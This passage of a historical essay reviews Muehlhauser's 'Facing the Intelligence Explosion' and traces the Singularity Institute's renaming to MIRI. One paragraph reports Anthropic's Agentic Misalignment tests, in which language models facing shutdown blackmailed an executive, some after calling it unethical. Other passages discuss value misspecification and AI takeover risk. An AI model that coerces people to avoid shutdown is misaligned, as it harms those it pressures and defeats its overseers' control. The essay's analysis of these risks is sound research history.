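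Muehlhauser expected readers to avoid these conclusions. *Don't Flinch Away* opens with Hiroo Onoda, the Japanese lieutenant who refused until 1974 to believe that the Second World War was over. The remedy is to prepare a "line of retreat" before weighing an unwelcome claim, by imagining that it is true and working out what you would do. One reader tried this and was not comforted, because if an intelligence explosion were close, he would feel obliged to give up the social causes he cared about and work on nothing else.

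*No God to Save Us* returns to Muehlhauser's loss of faith. He had once assumed that God would not allow human extinction, and he thought other people relied on democracy or technology to prevent it, but the laws of physics do not rule it out.

### The Outcome Pump

*Value is Complex and Fragile* starts with Muehlhauser's friend Niel, who wanted to buy a bike in Oxford that day and asked a virtual assistant in India to find one. Her first list included bikes from all over the world. As he corrected her, she offered mostly expensive bikes in Oxford, then children's bikes, then adult bikes that needed repair. People usually understand each other better because they share an evolved common sense. Muehlhauser argued that a mind with a different origin would not share it.

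He then borrowed a thought experiment from Yudkowsky about an Outcome Pump, a device with no mind that makes a chosen outcome more probable. It has a button that rolls back time if you regret the result. In the scenario, you are in a wheelchair and your mother is trapped in a burning building.

1. You ask the pump to get her out of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.
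2. You roll back time and ask again, this time without blowing up the building. She falls out of a window and breaks her neck.
3. After a dozen more attempts, you define "mother" by genes and birth, and ask for her to be sitting comfortably beside you within ten minutes, unharmed. Thirteen firemen rush in. One brings her out, and the other twelve die or suffer crippling injuries.

The third wish comes true in every detail. You didn't mention the firemen because nobody has a list of everything they would hate to see happen. People recognise most bad outcomes only when they see or imagine them, and in real life there is no button to undo the result. Muehlhauser concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human value system. Leaving out a single value could ruin the future. For example, a machine with every human value except the dislike of boredom might replay one excellent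 experience for ever.

This is convincing about short instructions to a powerful device. How far it applies to AI depends on whether a machine knows what people want, whether its makers can turn that knowledge into a goal, and whether the machine will then pursue that goal. Muehlhauser treated these as one question. He wrote that an alien mind "wouldn't know what not to do", which is false of today's language models. If asked for a cheap bike in Oxford, they would assume it should work and fit an adult, so they would do better than Niel's human assistant.

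In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett reassessed MIRI's older arguments in light of such abilities, in a LessWrong post called *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He argued that GPT-4 could judge outcomes about as sensibly as an ordinary person, so writing down a usable measure of human values had proved easier than MIRI had suggested. He did not claim that this would make an AI care about the measure. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it want to act on them. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his original essay saying that the Outcome Pump was about how complex human values are and was never meant to show what an AI couldn't understand.

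He is right about the pump, which has no mind. But Muehlhauser's chapter fits Barnett's account better. It ends with the warning that "we don't know what wish to make", and *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, the academic version by Muehlhauser and Helm, also stresses how hard it is to specify what people want. Specifying this has become easier, though a very powerful machine might still seek out cases where a model's judgement is wrong.

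The remaining worry is mostly about motivation, which the chapter hardly discusses. An earlier critique, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, attacked the FAQ on this point. It argued that a machine clever enough to take over the world would notice that forcing people onto a drip of pleasure chemicals was not what its makers had meant by making them happy. The machine probably would notice, but it would not necessarily stop. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a test of sixteen language models in fictional office scenarios. In one, a model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many of the models blackmailed him, and some first wrote in their reasoning that this was unethical. The result shows that a model can recognise an act as wrong and do it anyway. It doesn't show how often models would behave this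 way in ordinary use, because the researchers had deliberately left them few other options.

### Would the improvement be fast?

The thirteenth chapter tells the history of the universe through two bored spirits. Almost nothing happens for nine billion years, until a molecule starts to copy itself. Copying errors lead to better copiers, and eventually to brains. Humans share 99% of their coding DNA with chimpanzees, yet they built cities and spacecraft, when one might have expected them to be perhaps 50% better at getting what they want. Muehlhauser took this as a sign that changing how an agent thinks can achieve a great deal, even when blind evolution makes the change.

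A machine that could rewrite its own thinking would add a feedback loop. An early attempt, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, improved some of its own rules, used them to make a few more improvements and then stalled. Muehlhauser quoted a passage predicting that a young AI would also stall if left alone, so its programmers would have to help it improve. At some stage its improvements would become large enough to lead to others, and it would surpass people.

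The chapter does not explain why an AI would pass that point instead of stalling like Eurisko. Its main evidence is the comparison with chimpanzees, which helps less than it seems to. In Muehlhauser's account, farming, trade, writing and specialised work came between the human brain and the iPhone. People had modern brains long before they had farms. Much of their power came from pooling many people's discoveries, which is slower than one mind rewriting itself.

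The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar case against Yudkowsky in 2008, in a debate the two later published as a book. In its first chapter, "Fund UberTool?", Hanson imagined a company that plans to take over the world economy by using its tools to improve its tools. He wanted readers to ask why they would doubt such a company's plan but believe the same story about an AI.

Other critics questioned the loop. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote in their 2012 paper that when a machine improves itself, "it improves the intelligence that does the improving". *When Machines Improve Machines* gives the software engineer Ramez Naam's answer that engineers already use the latest technology to build the next. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* objects to treating intelligence as a "cornucopia" of new discoveries, since more intelligence need not make the next discovery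 any easier. The physicist David Deutsch saw nothing special in adding AI to a world that already had billions of general intelligences. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* gives the reply that digital minds could run faster, copy themselves and share one goal, which is a good answer to Deutsch but doesn't show how quickly the improvements would come.

In his published reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon, Hanson quoted their warning about machines more capable than people, but replaced the machines with "descendants". He argued that the fear made just as much sense, because each generation may dislike the values of a more powerful one that follows it, and faster change makes the conflict worse. He distrusted the remedy of fixing the values of all future minds, because somebody would have to control everyone who might build one. He called people who wanted this "value totalitarians".

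The comparison with descendants is imperfect, because children inherit most of their parents' nature and a machine need not. But Muehlhauser and Salamon were wary even of computer copies of human brains, which would inherit human nature, and Hanson's objection is strongest in that case.

### The race and the reward

One reader felt that the series stopped too soon and asked, "but now what?" Muehlhauser's answer is in *The AI Problem, with Solutions*. He compared humanity to a boulder on a mountain peak that must soon roll down one side or another, towards extinction, perhaps a permanent world dictatorship, or an intelligence explosion under human control. He recommended pursuing the last through "differential intellectual progress", which means advancing work that reduces risk faster than work that increases it. For AI, this meant safety research had to overtake capability research before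 anyone built a superhuman machine. He said capability research was ahead and widening its lead, but gave no figures.

He listed four technical problems as examples of safety research:

- *Self-modification.* An agent may want to build a successor that acts only on what it can prove. To approve it in advance, the agent must trust that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of mathematics can prove "if I can prove this statement, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The agent therefore can't give general approval to a successor that uses the same system.
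- *Changing pictures of the world.* This was the problem from the Friendly AI FAQ outline of keeping a goal when the AI's understanding of the world changes.
- *Finding out what people want.* The methods of the time for learning preferences were too weak. The alternative was to let people reflect on their values for a very long time, perhaps as brain emulations, but the technology for those might produce dangerous AI first.
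- *Moral uncertainty.* Philosophers may not settle ethics in time. Bostrom proposed a "parliament" in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain.

Most readers could not work on these problems, so Muehlhauser advised them to donate to MIRI, which he directed, or to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and to persuade others, especially AI researchers, philanthropists and clever young people. One reader called the plan hopeless because people had failed to control even the slow and visible harm from producing energy. Muehlhauser's plan required people to do better at controlling a faster technology, and he did not explain who would hold back capability research.

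The last chapter, *Engineering Utopia*, describes what success might bring: no pain, no ageing, goods assembled atom by atom, and lifetimes spent in simulated worlds. Muehlhauser's example of such a world is Pandora, from *Avatar*. He promised that life there would still have challenges and would not be boring, in keeping with his warning about boredom. He called all this a bare minimum and expected the real outcome to be stranger.

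Readers corrected parts of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. Muehlhauser had written that the average person once couldn't expect to live much past thirty, and one reader pointed out that this average was low because so many children died. Another objected to the line "Imagine a life without pain", which Muehlhauser had introduced as "something simple". The reader thought many people would take it to mean a life without sad music or other painful experiences they valued, and suggested abolishing only involuntary suffering.

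## The new name and the ebook, December 2012 to April 2013

Muehlhauser completed his web series in 2012 as *Facing the Singularity*. By the time it became an ebook the next year, both the series and the institute had dropped "Singularity" from their names. The institute had sold its name, but for months before the sale Muehlhauser had been thinking about giving it up.

### Looking for another name

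On 19 June 2012 Muehlhauser, in *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* (2012), told LessWrong about a potential supporter who had found the institute's website, sent its short summary to an AI researcher and asked whether the institute was serious. The researcher apparently saw the word "Singularity", skipped the summary and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves, which the summary didn't mention. A friend in Britain avoided the word because people he knew thought Kurzweil's Singularity "a bit mental". Muehlhauser wondered how many clever people the institute was losing this way. He added that changing the name was not originally his idea and would almost certainly not happen within a year.

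His own suggestions were the Center for AI Safety, the I. J. Good Institute, Beneficial Architectures Research and A.I. Impacts Research. Readers liked the Center for AI Safety best. One thought Beneficial Architectures sounded like research into earthquake safety, and another expected a "Good Institute" to be a charity or a religious group.

Several readers wanted the old name gone. One knew a distinguished academic who had dismissed the institute because of it. Another said explaining the different kinds of Singularity only made things worse, because to an outsider it sounded like a doctrinal quarrel among people obsessed with technology curves.

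Others doubted that the institute needed a new name. One reader pointed out that the case for an expensive and risky change rested on anecdotes, and suggested adding a line under the old name explaining what the institute did. The reader also noticed that the summary's first paragraph described AI that would "snowball" through a cascade of self-improvements. That sounds a lot like accelerating change, so the researcher in Muehlhauser's story might have read the summary after all. If so, a new name would not have prevented the mistake.

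Another doubter thought the old name attracted people who liked Kurzweil's ideas, some of whom were clever and comfortable with strange subjects. They proposed leaving the name to the Summit and starting a separate organisation for AI risk. Someone objected that the institute needed the Summit's revenue. Six months later, the institute was paid to separate the Summit from its AI risk work in much this way.

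One reader advised keeping safety and friendliness out of the name, because they made people think of Hollywood, and suggesting advanced technical research at somewhere like the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Of the advice readers gave, this was closest to what the institute eventually did. Another reader warned against the word "machine" because it suggested robots.

### The sale of the Summit

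On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the Singularity Summit. Kurzweil was co-founder and chancellor of the university, which taught business and government leaders about fast-changing technologies. The university was also acquiring the Singularity Institute brand and the address singularity.org, so the institute could not keep its name, whatever people on LessWrong wanted.

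In the press release, Muehlhauser said that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. He had made the same complaint less politely in June. In one paragraph the university credited the Singularity Institute with founding the Summit, and in another it credited Kurzweil and Thiel. The university planned to expand the conference to cover energy, medicine, entrepreneurship and design.

In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser called the sale part of the biggest shift in the institute's operations since 2006. For twelve years the institute had mostly built a movement, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes. He wrote that it now had enough supporters and potential researchers to declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The new Center for Applied Rationality had taken over the rationality training. Most of the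 money from the Summit went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", so the institute still had to raise money for its daily work. Its winter appeal brought in $230,000, half of it from donors who had promised to match other people's gifts.

The institute had already tried the kind of research it had in mind. In November Yudkowsky and three others spent a week in Berkeley on one mathematical problem, mainly to find out how big such a team should be and whether they could make progress. They thought their result was worth one to three papers. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) explained the result. Paradoxes such as "this sentence is false" normally prevent a logical system from defining truth for its own statements. The group found that a system which assigns probabilities to statements can avoid many of these paradoxes. They hoped that a similar method might get around Löb's theorem,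 which Muehlhauser had listed in his book as an obstacle to safe self-modification, but they had not yet tried it. This work was much closer to the mathematics quartz had asked for in 2011 than another introduction would have been.

### A deliberately vague name

The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. MIRI explained that it had agreed to the change to avoid confusion with Singularity University. Researchers had also told it in market research that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and that an organisation's name should be general because its work can change. MIRI therefore saw it as an advantage that the new name didn't describe its work in detail, and compared itself with the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory. It added that the name was easy to spell and pronounce, and suited its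 move towards technical research.

MIRI did not say how many people it had asked. The advice it received ruled out many of LessWrong's suggestions, which had put safety, risk or friendliness in the name. The announcement didn't mention Kurzweil, although his influence on the word "singularity" had been Muehlhauser's main argument in June. Perhaps mentioning him would have been awkward just after MIRI had sold the Summit to an organisation he had helped to found.

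Most LessWrong readers who commented were pleased with the change. One had always thought "Singularity" sounded pseudoscientific. Another reported that journalists almost always confused the institute with Singularity University, and a third said that people in the pub heard the name and said "ah, Kurzweil!" One reader disliked the change but suspected that this was nostalgia. Another remarked that the same people were still doing the same things. One reader found that the top search result for "Miri" was a *Star Trek* episode. The institute hadn't known the episode's plot, in which a disaster has left only children on a planet, and they refuse to believe that they are in danger.

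The new website opened on 28 February. According to MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013), the site's design reflected the move from "movement-building" to technical research, and the home page prominently featured the research and its advisers. Anissimov, who had handled the media work, had left in January. MIRI attributed his departure to the sale of the Summit and to "major changes" in its public communications strategy.

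MIRI released its most polished popular explanation as it was turning away from such work. MIRI's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion ebook* (2013) announced the book on 13 April, about two months after its February publication date. Buyers could choose what to pay for a package of three file formats, or get the book from Amazon or Apple. None of the copies had software locks, and MIRI encouraged readers to share them with friends. All proceeds went to MIRI's technical and strategic research. The same day, MIRI (2013) posted an update on its strategy for the year.

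### From "Singularity" to "intelligence explosion"

Muehlhauser's vocabulary began to change well before the sale. The landing page of August 2011 already used "intelligence explosion". *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* (lukeprog, 2011), a scholarly text from that December, used it too, although Muehlhauser's new series was called *Facing the Singularity*. For a while he seems to have kept the more famous term, "Singularity", for the public and used the more precise "intelligence explosion" with academics.

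| Text or organisation | Earlier name | Later name | Date of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAQ | *Singularity FAQ* | *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* | Between April 2011 and the version current in 2013 |
| Chapter by Muehlhauser and Helm | *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* | *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* | After 26 February 2012 |
| The institute | Singularity Institute | MIRI | 30 January 2013 |
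| Web series and ebook | *Facing the Singularity* | *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* | By 13 April 2013 |

The change is clearest in Muehlhauser's chapter with Helm. Muehlhauser asked LessWrong for comments on it in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*, and a draft of 26 February 2012 still had that title. The published title has "Intelligence Explosion" in place of "The Singularity". But the chapter appeared in the academic collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, and the chapter's abstract ends by giving "technological singularity" as another name for the event. Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter on the evidence for an intelligence explosion also used the newer term in its title.

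Muehlhauser and Helm also disliked the word "intelligence". They argued that people associate it with good qualities such as honesty and reliability, and so expect a very intelligent machine to be good. Even J. Storrs Hall, an AI researcher, had pointed out that criminals tend to have lower IQs to support the idea that machines might be more moral than people. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that IQ has little to do with machine intelligence. They replaced "superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer" to make clear that they meant only a machine that is very good at achieving its goals. One reader of the draft promised to adopt the new term, while another thought it over the top. Muehlhauser did not use it in his ebook's title.

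A LessWrong reader called Dannil disliked the ebook's new title for a different reason. Dannil thought the book was emotional, with its story of lost faith, its advice on facing unwelcome truths and its utopian ending. In Dannil's view, "Intelligence" sounded serious, which suited a research institute, but many people also found it geeky and boring, and "Explosion" had mostly negative associations. Over decades, science fiction, Kurzweil and the institute had made "Singularity" exciting, and Dannil thought this book could have given the word the solid basis it lacked. Dannil expected the old title to sell more copies.

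This may well have been true, but besides distributing more copies, Muehlhauser wanted to reach people who stopped reading when they saw "Singularity", and the old title would not have reached them. Dannil's point about consistency was better. The book's contents had changed less than its cover, and a sceptic who got past the new title would find "Singularity" in the first paragraph.

That paragraph in *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* still calls the arrival of machines smarter than people "the 'Singularity'", although Muehlhauser immediately says that it does not depend on Kurzweil's version. The opening text on the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page* predicts that machines will surpass people "and the human era will be over", a phrase the first chapter no longer includes. One reader objected that people might survive and that a good outcome could start a more humane era.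 Another answered that iron still exists although the Iron Age has ended. The chapter also now calls the event the most important in "our history" instead of "Earth's history", because a reader had asked whether it would really matter more than the origin of life.

The chapter also contains a small concession to komponisto, who had complained about the missing "the" before "Singularity Institute". Muehlhauser adds the article in brackets when he quotes his own account of joining "[the] Singularity Institute". A few paragraphs later, he omits it again in "Executive Director of Singularity Institute".

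Elsewhere MIRI used its new name for earlier works. Its copy of the 2012 chapter lists both writers' affiliation as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name the organization had not yet adopted. The FAQ's reference list names MIRI as the publisher of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001.

### Readers, translations and broken links

MIRI's announcement of the ebook gave no sales or download figures, but there are some signs of who read the series. Florent Berthet translated it into French, David Althaus and Dominik Seitz translated it into German, and there was also a podcast. One LessWrong reader shared the Spock chapter on Facebook, and another planned to recommend the whole book on his blog. The Computer History Museum's short biography, *Luke Muehlhauser*, mentions the FAQ and the series by their old titles.

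Berthet had chosen *Face à la Singularité* as the French title. A native speaker thought this sounded passive, as though the Singularity were simply going to happen to people, but Berthet preferred it because it was catchier. The native speaker then suggested *Affronter la Singularité* ("Confront the Singularity"), which Berthet found a bit aggressive.

An early reader of the series drew conclusions that Muehlhauser had not intended. In a blog post of 2 January 2012, also called *Facing the Singularity* (2012), the reader concluded that people might be struggling to survive in as little as ten years, and called for laws to prohibit research on AI and robotics. Muehlhauser had predicted only that machines would overtake people this century. The blogger probably proposed the ban before Muehlhauser had published his chapter on solutions.

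The book later moved from FacingTheSingularity.com to the landing page's address, IntelligenceExplosion.com. At one point the English site kept sending visitors to the German translation.

The sale of the old name also affected the ebook. One reader reported a dead link to a file called "SaME.pdf" on Singularity University's website. The initials fit *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, so the file was presumably the chapter written with Helm, which would have been on singularity.org before the university took over that address.

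Muehlhauser ran MIRI until 2015. He introduces himself in *About*, on the book's website, as MIRI's former Executive Director and a research analyst at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. MIRI kept the FAQ online with a notice that it might not represent the current views of MIRI or Muehlhauser.

MIRI returned to public communication about a decade after the ebook. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research, because it thought research into controlling AI was very unlikely to succeed in time. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They called for an international halt to developing superintelligence, which is closer to what the blogger wanted in January 2012 than to the research programme Muehlhauser had recommended.
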